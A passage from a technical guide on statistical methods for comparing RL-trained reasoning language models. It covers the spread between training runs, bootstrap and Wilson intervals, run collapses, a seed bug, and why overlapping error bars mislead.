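Evaluation noise, by contrast, adds to the spread between runs. The standard errors that Raoof and colleagues report for their tests would alone give that average a spread of about 0.9 points. Subtracting the variance due to this noise from the observed variance leaves a spread of roughly 0.5 points from everything else. Not all of this is chance, because the team tested the runs at different training steps and one run used a different learning rate.

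For VEPO, pooling the four groups of runs gives a standard deviation of 0.48 points. Three of the six tests are contests with only 30 or 40 problems. If each has 5.4 points of answer noise per pass, as AIME 2024 had for the small models that Hochlehnert and colleagues retested, together they add just under 0.3 points of noise to the six-test average at avg@32. Subtracting the variances leaves a standard deviation of about 0.4 points from training.

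That figure can't be applied to AIME alone, where answer noise at avg@32 is already about 1 point, twice the whole spread of the six-test average. VEPO's average gain of 2.2 points is 5 standard errors at the smaller model size and 6.4 at the larger, well above the threshold of 2.78 for three runs per method, so the repeated runs support a claim about the average. But the smaller model gained only 0.1 points on AIME 2025, and the runs provide little evidence about that contest.

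The closest evidence for AIME itself comes from Yeo and colleagues, whose runs still had a spread of about 0.7 points after evaluation noise was subtracted.

Verma's 5 points could have several explanations, and the chapter with the formula doesn't say which model or test the figure describes. It specifies that σ must be the spread across independent training runs, since the variation between checkpoints of a single run is a different quantity. But the spread across runs still includes evaluation noise. If a researcher scored each run with a single pass over AIME, the scores would have a standard deviation of about 5 points even if every checkpoint were equally good. In that case, sampling more answers would be the remedy that takes the least compute.

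### Three runs barely measure the spread

Almost all of these figures come from three runs per method. A standard deviation estimated from so few is itself very uncertain. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the true σ is the estimate multiplied by these factors:

| Training runs | Lower end | Upper end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.45 | 32 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 2.9 |
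| 10 | 0.69 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 0.76 | 1.5 |

Suppose three pilot runs give an estimate of 0.5 points for σ. The true value could be anywhere from 0.26 to 3.1 points. Detecting a 2-point gain would take two runs per method if σ is 0.26 and about 40 if it is 3.1. A researcher who plans the main study around the 0.5-point estimate may end up with far too few runs.

Much of the disagreement between the smaller spreads in the previous table could therefore be chance. Li found that DPO varied more with a 3-billion-parameter model than with a 1.5-billion one, and suggests that stability may depend on scale. That difference could also be chance, because the larger model had only two runs, which scored 16.45% and 12.43%.

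The paper's standard deviations for DPO are also too small, because it divides the sum of squared deviations by the number of runs, and a sample estimate should divide by one less than that. The correction raises the standard deviation from 2.01 to 2.84 points for the larger model, which had two runs, and from 0.61 to 0.75 for the smaller one, which had three. Even so, with so few runs, chance could easily produce the difference between the two models' standard deviations.

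Pooling runs from several methods improves the estimate of σ if the methods have similar spreads. VEPO's four groups of three runs give eight degrees of freedom when pooled, compared with two from a single group, which narrows the interval around 0.48 to between 0.32 and 0.92. A laboratory that records its repeated runs can also improve its estimate over time, if the model, test and length of training stay about the same.

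Researchers should use pilot runs to choose the number of training runs, preferably with a σ from the upper part of its confidence interval, and then carry out that many whatever the early results look like. Starting with three runs and adding more until the gain becomes significant raises the false-alarm rate above 5%, because each extra check is another chance for random variation to pass the threshold.

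### Collapsed runs and two-peaked results

The power formula also assumes that scores cluster around one typical value. The three Greek runs, which scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, don't seem to do that. Their mean is 73.8, which is at least 2.4 points away from every run.

The low run scored 35.6 on logic problems, while the other two scored 56.2 and 54.0. It also failed to write its final answer in the requested form 41% of the time, against 10% and 3% for the others. Kirouane and Petrocheilos interpret this as an occasional failure that affects roughly one run in three. That is reasonable, but one failure in three runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 1% to 91%. They also used the power formula with their σ of 4.4 to calculate that they would need about 11 runs per recipe to detect their largest effect, 6.3 points, with 90% power. If the distribution of results really has two peaks,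 that number is only a rough guide.

Small studies can easily miss a rare collapse. Suppose GRPO always scores about 40% on some test. A new variant scores 44% in 90% of runs but collapses to 4% in the other 10%, so both methods have a mean of 40%. A study with three runs of the variant has a 73% chance of seeing no collapse, and would then report a steady 4-point lead. With ten runs, the chance of seeing no collapse is still 35%. It takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

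The mean may not be the right summary once the researcher knows about the collapses. A laboratory that can recognise a failed run will discard it and train again. It gets a model that scores 44% for about 11% more compute on average, or less if it notices the collapse early. A laboratory that can train only once has a 10% chance of ending up with a useless model. A paper should therefore report the score of every run, the number that collapsed, and the mean with and without them.

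Researchers should drop failed runs only under a rule that applies equally to both methods. They should set the rule before looking at test scores and base it on another measure, such as accuracy on validation problems. Otherwise, they can easily dismiss a bad run of the new method as a technical failure while treating a bad run of GRPO as typical.

Robust averages can hide a rare training collapse. Agarwal and colleagues recommended the interquartile mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the scores. This reduces the effect of one freak result on a comparison, but it would also exclude a single collapse in a set of ten runs. They also recommended plotting the whole distribution of scores, which would show the collapse.

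Collapse can also depend on when the researcher stops training. In the main run of Raoof and colleagues, the average reward rose to about 0.51, then fell to about 0.13 as the model spent increasingly long on each task and ran out of time. They used a checkpoint from before the fall. If runs collapse at different steps, testing them all at a fixed step will measure some before they collapse and others after, so the scores will have two peaks.

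### Different seeds, identical runs

Identical scores from different training seeds can be a sign of a bug. Li built the OXRL training framework to compare many methods under the same conditions. Li used DPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model with the seeds 42, 123 and 456, and all three runs scored exactly 51.18%.

The cause was DistributedSampler, the PyTorch component that sets the order of the training examples. It uses seed 0 unless the program sets another, and OXRL never passed on the researcher's seed. DPO doesn't generate rollouts, so the seed should mainly have changed the order of the data. Instead, the three runs made identical updates and produced identical models.

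After fixing the bug, Li trained DPO and four other methods again:

| Method | Score before the fix | Three runs after the fix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.66 | 53.90, 55.19, 53.98 |
| IPO | 52.39 | 52.54, 52.16, 52.01 |
| KTO | 51.71 | 51.33, 53.22, 48.90 |
| DPO | 51.18 | 49.58, 49.43, 48.22 |
| SimPO | 43.44 | 36.85, 38.06, 41.09 |

The original DPO and SimPO scores were higher than any of their new ones, and SimPO's was 4.8 points above its new mean. The three original runs that had seemed to agree perfectly were a single run, which apparently scored high by chance.

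Some of the paper's other results may have a related problem. In the comparison of 20 DPO variants, 12 had identical final losses across all five seeds, yet every variant's accuracy varied between seeds. Identical models that always choose the most likely token should get identical scores, apart from small rounding effects, so it is unclear what the variation in accuracy measures.

The bug would be harder to notice in reinforcement learning. Rollouts are random, so the runs would still produce different models and scores. But every run would use the problems in the same order, so the measured spread would leave out any variation due to problem order.

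To check that changing the seed actually changes the run, researchers can record which problems appear in the first few batches and confirm that the lists differ between seeds. Comparing the loss at each step and a checksum of the final weights reveals runs that are completely identical. It also helps to log a separate seed for each source of randomness, including the order of the data, the rollouts, any newly added weights and the answers sampled during testing.

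### Another training run or more test answers

A researcher with a fixed budget can spend it on more training runs or on more answers from each checkpoint. Let c_T be the cost of a training run and c_A the cost of one test answer. σ_T is the standard deviation of the checkpoints' true accuracies on this test, and σ_A is the square root of the answer variance. On a fixed set of problems, the earlier variance formula for s runs, n problems and k answers per problem then reduces to

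$$\text{Var} = \frac{1}{s}\left(\sigma_T^2 + \frac{\sigma_A^2}{nk}\right)$$

A budget B pays for s = B/(c_T + nk·c_A) runs. Substituting this gives

$$\text{Var} = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sigma_T^2 + \frac{\sigma_A^2}{nk}\right)\left(c_T + nk\,c_A\right)$$

After multiplying out the brackets, only two terms depend on the number of answers. One, σ_T²c_A·nk, grows with it, and the other, σ_A²c_T/(nk), shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

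$$nk = \frac{\sigma_A}{\sigma_T}\sqrt{\frac{c_T}{c_A}}$$

The best number of answers per run doesn't depend on the budget, so a laboratory with more money should train more runs and keep the number of answers per run the same.

The GRPO run in the earlier example generated 512,000 rollouts. If generating a token takes four times as much GPU time as training on it, the whole run takes as much GPU time as generating 640,000 test answers of the same length. For R1-Distill-1.5B on AIME 2024, σ_A is about 26 points, so if σ_T is 1 point, the best number of test answers per run is 26 × √640,000, or about 21,000. That is about 700 answers to each of the 30 problems, and generating them adds only 3.3% to the run's GPU time.

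| Answers per problem | Standard deviation of the runs' scores | Added cost per run | Runs per method to detect 2 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.9 | Under 0.01% | 96 |
| 32 | 1.3 | 0.15% | 8 |
| 128 | 1.1 | 0.6% | 6 |
| 700 | 1.0 | 3.3% | 6 |

Sampling 32 answers per problem instead of 1 saves 88 training runs per method and takes almost no extra compute. Sampling 128 saves two more. Going beyond 128 helps little, because the remaining spread in scores comes from training.

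These figures are for testing one checkpoint per run. Sampling 700 answers per problem from each of 20 checkpoints would take about two-thirds as much compute as training, so it makes sense to sample fewer answers while tracking the learning curve and save the large sample for the final checkpoint. For a claim about contest mathematics in general, spreading the same number of answers over more problems is better.

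### When the runs cost too much

Even six or eight runs per method can take too much compute. The main run of Raoof and colleagues used 24 GPUs for about 46 hours, or 1,100 GPU-hours. Sixteen such runs for each of two methods would take about 35,000 GPU-hours. Requiring every paper to have 80% power for a 2-point gain would keep most university groups from doing research on models of that size.

The objection is much weaker at small scale. Li's SGRPO runs took two GPUs about 84 minutes each. At that rate, even 198 runs would take about 550 GPU-hours, half as many as the single run above, though Li's GPUs were faster. They would cost about $1,700 at Li's assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour. These were short runs with short answers, and a ranking found on a small model may not hold on a larger one, but repeated training is affordable for at least the first test of an idea.

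Researchers can also lower σ. Sampling more answers does this with the least compute, and averaging over several tests helps if the claim is about mathematics in general. Comparing runs with matched seeds may help too. In an example Verma reports, runs with a compressed 4-bit number format had about a third of the standard deviation of runs with the usual 16-bit format, which cut the number of runs needed for the same claim from 56 to about 7. A stable set-up is only useful if it trains good models, though. Verma had also claimed, from one seed, that the 4-bit format caused no loss of quality, but withdrew that claim after checking it against the power calculation.

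One run is enough for a claim about a particular checkpoint, such as that it is the best available model of its size, because the claim doesn't depend on what another run would have produced. Verma also defends a single-seed measurement of EAGLE-3, a technique for generating text faster, because the result was an average over many prompts and barely changed with temperature. Neither argument justifies attributing a 2-point gain to a training method after one run.

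If the budget allows only three runs and σ is about 1 point, the study can reliably detect gains of about 3 points. A smaller gain may still be worth publishing as a preliminary result so that other groups can add runs. The paper should report how large a gain the study could have detected, because readers might otherwise take a null result as evidence that the methods are equally good.

### One long run or several short ones

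A group with 10,000 GPU-hours per method could do one long run or five runs of 2,000 GPU-hours each. The case for the long run is strongest when learning curves cross. In the earlier example, the fast method led after 2,000 GPU-hours, but the slow one led by 7 points after 10,000. Five short runs would measure the early lead precisely, but anyone who planned to train longer would choose the wrong method based on them. With a σ of 1 point, the difference between two single long runs has a standard error of 1.4 points, so the 7-point lead would be hard to explain by chance.

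One long run of each method can't distinguish a 2-point gain from luck, while five short runs of each would detect it about 79% of the time if σ is 1 point. Several short runs are therefore better for measuring small differences between methods whose curves have similar shapes.

Fitting a curve to the checkpoints of a long run, as Khatri and colleagues did, averages out much of the evaluation noise. But an unlucky start can hold back every checkpoint in the run. The points can still lie close to a smooth curve, so an error bar calculated from their distance to it will be too small. Measuring the spread between runs requires repeating the training, which is why Khatri and colleagues trained their final recipe three times.

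When a researcher repeats only one method and uses its standard deviation between runs, σ, to judge single runs of other methods, a difference must be large to be significant. If σ were known exactly, two single runs would have to differ by 2.8σ. If σ is estimated from three runs, the threshold is 6.1 times the estimate, because the t-distribution has only two degrees of freedom. For an estimated σ of 0.5 points, the threshold is 3.0 points instead of 1.4. Both thresholds assume that the other methods vary as much as the repeated one.

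In a mixed design, the researcher trains each method several times at a modest budget, to estimate the spread between runs and look for early collapses, then continues at least one run of each method to full length. The long runs are needed even when the short ones agree closely. In the main run of Raoof and colleagues, the reward peaked around step 35 of 48, so a study that stopped at step 30 would have missed the collapse, however many times it repeated the training.

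## What a bootstrap interval covers and when it is too narrow

A study that computes a score from graded answers needs an interval around that score. Many researchers compute one with the bootstrap, which uses the observed data as a stand-in for the population they came from. A program draws new data sets from the observed one and measures how much the score varies between them. The interval depends on whether the program draws answers, problems or training runs, and papers often don't report which.

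### The percentile bootstrap on five problems

The simplest version is the percentile bootstrap:

1. Choose the unit to resample, such as the problem.
2. Draw as many units as the data contain, at random and with replacement. Some will appear several times and others not at all.
3. Compute the score on this resample.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, often 1,000 or more.
5. Sort the resulting scores and report the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the 95% interval.

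Suppose a checkpoint gives four answers to each of five problems, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

| Problem | Answers | Share correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 100% |
| B | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 75% |
| C | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 25% |
| D | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0% |
| E | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0% |

The avg@4 is 40%. If the program resamples problems, it keeps each problem's four answers together. One resample might be D, A, A, C, E, which scores 45%. Another might be E, B, D, D, C, which scores 20%. The 95% interval runs from 5% to 75%, the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles over all possible resamples.

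The program could instead keep all five problems and redraw four answers for each from that problem's own answers. Only the scores for problems B and C then vary, and the interval is 30% to 50%.

A third method pools the 20 answers and draws 20 from the pool, which gives an interval of 20% to 60%. It treats answers to the same problem as independent, which is the mistake Miller warned about.

### More resamples are not more data

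Rerunning the bootstrap gives slightly different endpoints because the draws are random. With 1,000 resamples, about 25 should fall below the true 2.5th percentile, but by chance the number could easily be 15 or 35, so the reported lower end could be anywhere from the 1.5th to the 3.5th percentile. With 20,000 resamples, it would lie between about the 2.3rd and the 2.7th.

Extra resamples reduce only this computational noise. The five problems have 5⁵ = 3,125 possible resamples, so a computer can list them all and find the endpoints exactly. The interval is still 5% to 75%, because the data still cover only five problems.

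Hochlehnert and colleagues use "bootstrapping" differently, to mean averaging repeated evaluations. Their examples are DeepSeek, which averaged 64 passes over a test, and DeepScaleR, which averaged 16. Averaging makes a score more precise because each pass samples new answers, whereas resampling reuses old answers and doesn't change the score's precision.

### Choosing what to resample

Each choice of unit corresponds to a different claim:

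| What the program resamples | Claim the interval supports | Variation it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers within each problem | This checkpoint's accuracy on these problems | Other problems, other training runs |
| Problems, each with all its answers | This checkpoint's accuracy on similar problems | Other training runs |
| Training runs, each with all its results | The method's average accuracy on these problems | Other problems |
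| Runs and problems together | The method's average accuracy on similar problems | Other starting models, training data and settings |

For R1-Distill on AIME 2024, the intervals of ±1.7 and ±13 points calculated earlier correspond to the first two rows.

Resampling whole problems already includes answer noise, because each problem's observed score contains some. Redrawing the answers as well would count that noise twice.

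Resampling answers within problems works poorly when each problem has only a few answers. With k answers per problem, it gives on average (k − 1)/k of the true answer variance, so with four answers the variance is a quarter too small. With one answer per problem, every resample is identical and the interval has no width.

Resampling the answers to each problem also distorts pass@k. Suppose a model solves a problem in one of 32 answers, which counts as a success for pass@32. A resample of those 32 answers misses the correct one 36% of the time, so the resampled scores tend to be lower than the observed score. Resampling whole problems avoids this because each problem keeps its original pass@32.

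The appropriate unit to resample can also be larger than a training run. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 published models with the models they started from and divided each gain into parts, including finishing (answering before the token limit) and reliability (being right more often after finishing). On physics problems, at the token limits of the original training, finishing made up 45% of the change and reliability 49%.

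These 20 models came from only seven starting models, and eight of the 20 shared the same one. If that starting model often runs out of tokens, all eight comparisons may show large finishing gains. When Yang resampled the seven starting models instead of the problems, the intervals widened to 18–59% for finishing and 38–70% for reliability. These intervals overlap too much to tell whether finishing or reliability is the larger part at those limits for starting models in general.

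### Adding the gap between two training runs

Yang also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on physics problems, comparing plain reinforcement learning with several variants that supplied information about how to set up each problem. The plain control had two training runs, and each variant had one. The intervals come from resampling the 87 held-out test problems 20,000 times, so they leave out the variation between training runs.

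Comparing each variant with both control runs gives an idea of what is missing. The differences below are in percentage points, with 95% intervals in parentheses:

| Variant | Against first control run | Against second control run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hint in the prompt | +0.9 (−1.4 to 3.2) | +1.9 (−0.1 to 3.9) |
| Model writes its own setup, lenient judge | −2.9 (−5.4 to −0.7) | −2.1 (−4.2 to 0.0) |
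| Model writes its own setup, strict judge | −3.6 (−6.0 to −1.5) | −2.7 (−4.6 to −1.0) |
| Correct hinted answers added to failed groups | −5.2 (−7.6 to −3.0) | −4.1 (−6.8 to −1.8) |

Using one control run instead of the other changes every difference by about 1 point. After adding the variance between the two control runs, Yang estimated the smallest detectable effect at about 0.03 (3 points) and made no claims based on smaller differences.

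The published intervals roughly reproduce that figure. The first interval for the hint extends 2.3 points on either side, which implies a standard error of 1.17 points from the choice of problems. The 1-point gap between the control runs suggests a standard error of about 1.0 point for the difference between any two single runs. The combined standard error is √(1.17² + 1.0²) = 1.54 points, so a 95% interval would extend 1.96 × 1.54 = 3.0 points on either side.

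The 2.9-point difference in the lenient-judge result could come from the choice of problems and chance variation in training combined. It is therefore not enough to conclude that the variant does harm, even though the first interval excludes zero. Adding hinted answers had a larger effect, and both comparisons exceed the threshold.

Even the 3 points are only a rough guide. The true effect would have to be about 4.3 points for the comparison to have 80% power, and the estimate of training variation comes from only two runs.

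### Why bootstrapping three runs fails

Three runs per method are too few for a bootstrap that resamples the runs themselves. Li's three DPO runs after the seed fix scored 49.58, 49.43 and 48.22. A resample draws three of these scores with replacement, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 equally likely outcomes. Only one outcome draws the lowest score three times, so the lowest possible average, 48.22, has a probability of 1/27, or 3.7%.

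That is more than 2.5%, so the 2.5th percentile is the lowest run's score, and for the same reason the 97.5th percentile is the highest run's score. The "95% interval" is therefore the range of the data, 48.2 to 49.6, however many resamples the program draws.

If the scores have a symmetric distribution, the range from the lowest to the highest of three runs contains the true mean 75% of the time. Each run has an even chance of falling above or below the mean, and the range misses the mean only if all three fall on the same side, which happens with probability 2 × (1/2)³ = 25%. With two runs, the coverage is 50%.

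BCa, a refinement of the percentile bootstrap, can't fix this. It chooses different percentiles of the resampled averages, but those averages can't lie outside the range of the observed scores. With five runs, that range contains the true mean 94% of the time, so 95% coverage requires at least six runs. The percentile interval is narrower than the full range with more than three runs. For normally distributed scores, its coverage is about 85% with five runs, 90% with ten and 93% with twenty.

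A t interval for the same three DPO runs is 47.2 to 50.9, nearly three times as wide as the bootstrap interval. If the scores are normally distributed, the t interval has 95% coverage with two or more runs.

### Coverage with 30 problems

Bootstrapping AIME's 30 problems can still give intervals that are too narrow, even though 30 is ten times the number of runs in a typical study. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) measured coverage by simulation. For right-or-wrong scores with one answer per problem, it used twelve true accuracies from 2% to 98% and generated 2,000 data sets for each combination of accuracy and test size. The table gives the percentage of nominal 95% intervals that contained the true value. The Wilson interval is calculated from a formula for proportions, without resampling.

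| Problems | Percentile bootstrap | BCa | Wilson |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 69.4 | 67.8 | 95.6 |
| 30 | 79.7 | 79.2 | 95.9 |
| 50 | 87.8 | 87.9 | 95.2 |
| 100 | 91.4 | 92.9 | 94.6 |

On tests the size of AIME, the bootstrap intervals missed the true value about 20% of the time, four times as often as they should. In the worst combination of accuracy and test size, the percentile bootstrap interval contained the true value only 17% of the time. Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals for tests with fewer than 100 items.

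The bootstrap did better on real results. For this part, Arawjo drew small samples from the results of larger benchmarks and used each full benchmark's average as the true value:

| Problems | Percentile bootstrap | BCa | Wilson |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 85.5 | 83.2 | 96.1 |
| 30 | 90.9 | 90.7 | 95.6 |
| 50 | 93.6 | 93.9 | 95.8 |
| 100 | 95.3 | 95.9 | 96.2 |

The difference probably arose because seven of the twelve simulated accuracies were at most 10% or at least 90%, where the bootstrap does worst. The real scores were probably closer to 50%, where intervals are widest, because their bootstrap intervals were about 30% wider on average.

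### Scores near 0% and 100%

If a model gets all 30 problems wrong, every resample also consists of 30 wrong answers. The bootstrap interval is then 0% to 0%, as if the model could never solve such a problem. The Wilson interval for x correct answers out of n, with p̂ = x/n and z = 1.96, is

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

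The terms with z² keep the interval from shrinking to nothing when p̂ is 0 or 1. They also pull its centre toward 50%.

| Correct out of 30 | Percentile bootstrap | Wilson |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 11.4% |
| 1 | 0% to 10.0% | 0.6% to 16.7% |
| 9 | 13.3% to 46.7% | 16.7% to 47.9% |
| 15 | 33.3% to 66.7% | 33.2% to 66.8% |
| 30 | 100% to 100% | 88.6% to 100% |

A model with a true accuracy of 2% gets all 30 problems wrong 55% of the time. The bootstrap interval then contains only 0%, so coverage is 45%. Coverage rises to 78% at a true accuracy of 5%, and to between 90% and 95% at around 30%. For a single pass over AIME by a model like R1-Distill, the interval is only slightly too narrow. The problem is much worse for hard tests and weak models. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 3.9% on the 33 HMMT problems. With one answer per problem, a model with that accuracy would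 get every problem wrong on about a quarter of such tests.

The usual normal approximation, p̂ ± 1.96 standard errors, fails in the same way because its standard error is zero when p̂ is 0 or 1. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova argue against using it on tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, and this failure supports their argument. In Arawjo's simulation, the approximation's coverage was 80% with 30 questions and 91% with 100, but on the real results it was 91% with 30 and 95% with 100. A few hundred questions is a sensible minimum when accuracy could be close to 0% or 100%, but is probably higher than necessary for scores in the middle.

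BCa has a better reputation than these results suggest. It corrects for bias by counting how many resampled scores fall below the original score, and for skew by checking how the score changes when each observation is left out. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (Mitra, 2026) tested it on moderately skewed continuous data. With 50 observations, BCa intervals covered the true value 94.3% of the time, compared with 91.2% for the percentile bootstrap.

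The two studies are compatible. In Mitra's data the observations always differ from one another, so BCa can measure and correct their skew. When all the answers are wrong, the data have no variation, and the BCa interval collapses just as the percentile interval does. Mitra's exact figures may be somewhat off, because the same test gives ordinary t intervals a coverage of 88.7%, when theory predicts about 94% for data with that much skew.

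### Wilson and Bayesian intervals for single answers

For one checkpoint and one answer per problem, the Wilson interval is a good default. It accounts for both the choice of problems and the randomness of the answers, since each problem contributes one random answer. In Arawjo's simulation, its coverage was at least 90.8% for every combination of accuracy and test size.

Its main weakness is that it accepts only a count of independent right and wrong answers, so a researcher with 32 answers to each of 30 problems can't enter 960 as n. Using one answer per problem would be valid but would waste the other 31.

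A Bayesian interval starts from a prior and updates it with the test results. The prior is a distribution that describes which accuracies are plausible before the test. If it treats all accuracies as equally plausible, 0 correct out of 30 gives an interval of 0.1% to 11.2%. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative that gives more weight to accuracies near 0% and 100%, lowers the upper end to about 8%. In Arawjo's simulation with 30 problems, intervals using the Jeffreys prior had 95.0% coverage, about as good as Wilson intervals. The drawback is that the interval depends on the prior, especially when there are few results or they are all the same. A researcher should choose the prior before seeing the score and name it in the paper.

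### Averages over many answers per problem

Most papers on reasoning models report avg@k, so each problem contributes a fraction between 0 and 1. The results for right-or-wrong data don't apply directly to these fractions. Arawjo also simulated continuous scores, including ones where most items score zero. With 30 items, the percentile bootstrap had 90.5% coverage, and an interval called logit-t had 95.3%.

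The logit-t method converts the average to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), computes a t interval on that scale and converts its endpoints back to percentages. In the example with five problems, the average is 40% with a standard error of 20.3 points. An ordinary t interval runs from −16% to 96%, which includes impossible negative accuracies. The logit-t interval runs from 6% to 87%, compared with 5% to 75% for the percentile bootstrap.

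If every problem has the same score, the logit-t interval also has zero width, and Arawjo's software switches to another formula. The evidence for using the logit-t interval with avg@k is somewhat indirect, because the real continuous data in that study were mostly measures of how closely a model's text matched a reference, and none were scores averaged over repeated answers to mathematics problems.

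### t intervals over runs

For a claim about a method on a fixed set of problems, the researcher can compute one score for each training run and a t interval from those scores. The interval accounts for randomness in both training and the model's answers, but not for the choice of problems.

The t interval from three runs is wide because three runs provide little information, so its width is not a good reason to bootstrap instead. The t interval's more serious weakness is that it assumes a normal distribution, which is wrong for methods whose training runs occasionally collapse.

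### Resampling runs and problems together

The broadest claim in the table above, about a method's accuracy on similar problems, requires both runs and problems to vary. One approach is hierarchical resampling, which draws units at more than one level. Suppose three runs are each scored on the same 30 problems, giving a grid of scores with three rows and 30 columns. For each resample, the program draws three rows and, separately, 30 columns, both with replacement. It then averages the cells where the drawn rows and columns cross.

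Each resample must use the same problems (columns) for every run (row), because a hard AIME paper is hard for all three runs. If the program drew a new set of problems for each run, easier problems in one run would often partly offset harder ones in another, and the interval would be too narrow.

This procedure still has only three runs to draw from, so on average it gives two-thirds of the true variance from training, just as resampling four answers gives three-quarters of the answer variance. It also overstates the variance from noise specific to one run on one problem, which it counts about three times, through the rows, the columns and their combination. This excess is usually small when there are many answers per problem.

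Having few training runs may hardly affect the uncertainty in a single method's score. On AIME 2024, R1-Distill's score had a standard error of 6.7 points from the choice of problems. If the standard deviation across runs is 0.7 points, as in Yeo and colleagues' experiments, averaging three runs adds a standard error of only 0.4, and the total is still 6.7. Training variation matters much more when two methods are compared on the same problems, because most of the effect of problem difficulty cancels out.

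### Mixed models

A mixed model estimates the variation between runs and between problems from all the answers at once. A simple version is

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1 - p_{ij}} = \mu + a_i + b_j$$

Here p_ij is the chance that run i answers problem j correctly, and μ sets the overall level. The run effect a_i and the problem effect b_j are random, usually normally distributed, and the software estimates their variances. A mixed model handles missing results and different numbers of answers per problem more easily than the bootstrap does. To compare methods, the researcher adds a term for the method.

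Yang used a simpler model of this kind for the published models, with a random effect for each starting model and a t interval based on the seven starting models. For the 16 published models whose starting model usually finished within the token limit, reliability contributed 3.3 points more than finishing, with an interval of 1.6 to 4.9. For all 20, the difference was 1.4 points, with an interval of −2.6 to 5.3. The other four had mostly gained by finishing, so the average depends heavily on which models the study includes.

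With only three runs, software often estimates the variance between runs as exactly zero, so the interval leaves out any variation from training again. This could easily happen with the EntropyAdv runs of Yeo and colleagues, where subtracting answer noise leaves no variance to attribute to training. A Bayesian mixed model can avoid a zero estimate by using a prior based on earlier experiments, but with three runs the prior may largely determine the width of the interval.

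There is also less evidence about how well these methods work. Arawjo's software includes intervals for repeated evaluation runs, but the paper leaves testing them to future work. A researcher can check coverage by simulating data with the study's number of runs and problems and a range of plausible variances. With only three runs, the safest approach is to publish all three scores, a t interval over the runs, and a separate interval for the choice of problems.

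## Why overlapping intervals mislead, and how to test the difference instead

A comparison of two methods should use the difference between their scores, which has its own standard error that neither method's interval shows. Readers often check whether the two intervals overlap instead. They can then wrongly conclude that the methods are equally good when the intervals overlap, or that one is better when there is a gap.

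### Overlap can hide a real difference

Suppose one checkpoint scores 40% and another 46%, each with an independent standard error of 2 points. Their 95% intervals, 36.1% to 43.9% and 42.1% to 49.9%, overlap. The 6-point difference has a standard error of 2 × √2 = 2.83 points, so its 95% interval is 0.5 to 11.5 points. If the checkpoints were equally good, the chance of a difference at least this large (the p-value) would be 0.034, so the difference is significant at the usual threshold of 0.05.

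When both scores have the same standard error, their 95% intervals separate only if the difference exceeds 1.96 + 1.96 = 3.92 standard errors. A test of the difference requires only 1.96 × √2 = 2.77 standard errors, so a difference between 2.77 and 3.92 is significant even though the intervals overlap. The overlap rule is too strict because it adds the two margins of error, as if both scores were likely to be far off in opposite directions at once. Independent errors partly cancel, so the test adds their variances instead.

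Schenker and Gentleman showed in *On Judging the Significance of Differences by Examining the Overlap Between Confidence Intervals* (2001) that the overlap rule misses real differences more often than the standard test does. If the standard test has an 80% chance of detecting a gain, the intervals have only a 51% chance of separating. The two authors advised against using the rule for formal testing unless the information for a proper test is unavailable.

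In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) treated overlapping intervals as evidence of parity for one model but not for another. The study trained models to write code in ten short rounds, comparing plain training with CARE, a method that chooses which checkpoint and settings to continue with after each round. With a 7-billion-parameter model, CARE scored 13.8% and plain training 11.8%. Lin called this parity because the intervals overlapped heavily, and added that an interval for the difference included zero. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the intervals also overlapped (6.3% to 12.7% for CARE and 2.1% to 9.5% for plain training). But a bootstrap of the differences between runs with the same seed gave an interval of 0.4 to 8.9 points, and Lin concluded that CARE was better.

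The second conclusion is based on the right quantity, the difference between paired runs, but its interval is probably too narrow. Percentile bootstrap intervals from five runs cover the true value only about 85% of the time. The five differences were +11.1, +10.2, +1.7, +1.7 and −1.6 points, and a t interval for them is −2.4 to 11.7, which includes zero. CARE may well help the smaller model, but five pairs of runs don't establish that it does.

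### A gap can appear by luck

A gap between two correctly calculated 95% intervals is strong evidence of a difference. But many error bars in papers are not 95% intervals, or leave out the variation between training runs. This table shows how often a gap appears between two equally good methods:

| What the bars show | Chance of a gap |
| --- | --- |
| 95% intervals with the correct standard error | 0.6% |
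| One standard error on each side | 16% |
| Range of three training runs | 10% |
| Range of two training runs | 33% |
| 95% intervals that cover only answer noise (example below) | 42% |

If two methods are identical and each is run three times, their ranges from lowest to highest score separate 10% of the time. There are 20 equally likely ways to choose which three of the six scores belong to the first method, and in two of them one method has the three highest scores. A 95% percentile bootstrap interval from three runs covers the same range, so these intervals also separate 10% of the time.

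The last row uses the spreads that Yeo and colleagues measured for GRPO on AIME 2026, which were 0.5 points between evaluation repeats and 1.7 between training runs. Suppose a researcher trains GRPO twice and calculates an interval of about ±1 point for each checkpoint from evaluation repeats alone. The two scores would typically differ by more than 1 point, and the intervals would not overlap in 42% of such experiments, even though both runs use the same method.

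In one published comparison, the error bars don't overlap, yet the difference isn't statistically significant. *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (Venkatkrishna, Daheim and Gurevych, 2026) tested C3PO, which adds random noise to the model's weights while it generates rollouts. Starting from a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, C3PO averaged 44.04 over six mathematics tests with a standard error of 0.46, and GRPO averaged 42.99 with a standard error of 0.51. Error bars of one standard error narrowly avoid overlapping, but the difference between the averages is only 1.5 times the standard error of that difference, which gives a p-value of 0.13.

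### The variance of a difference

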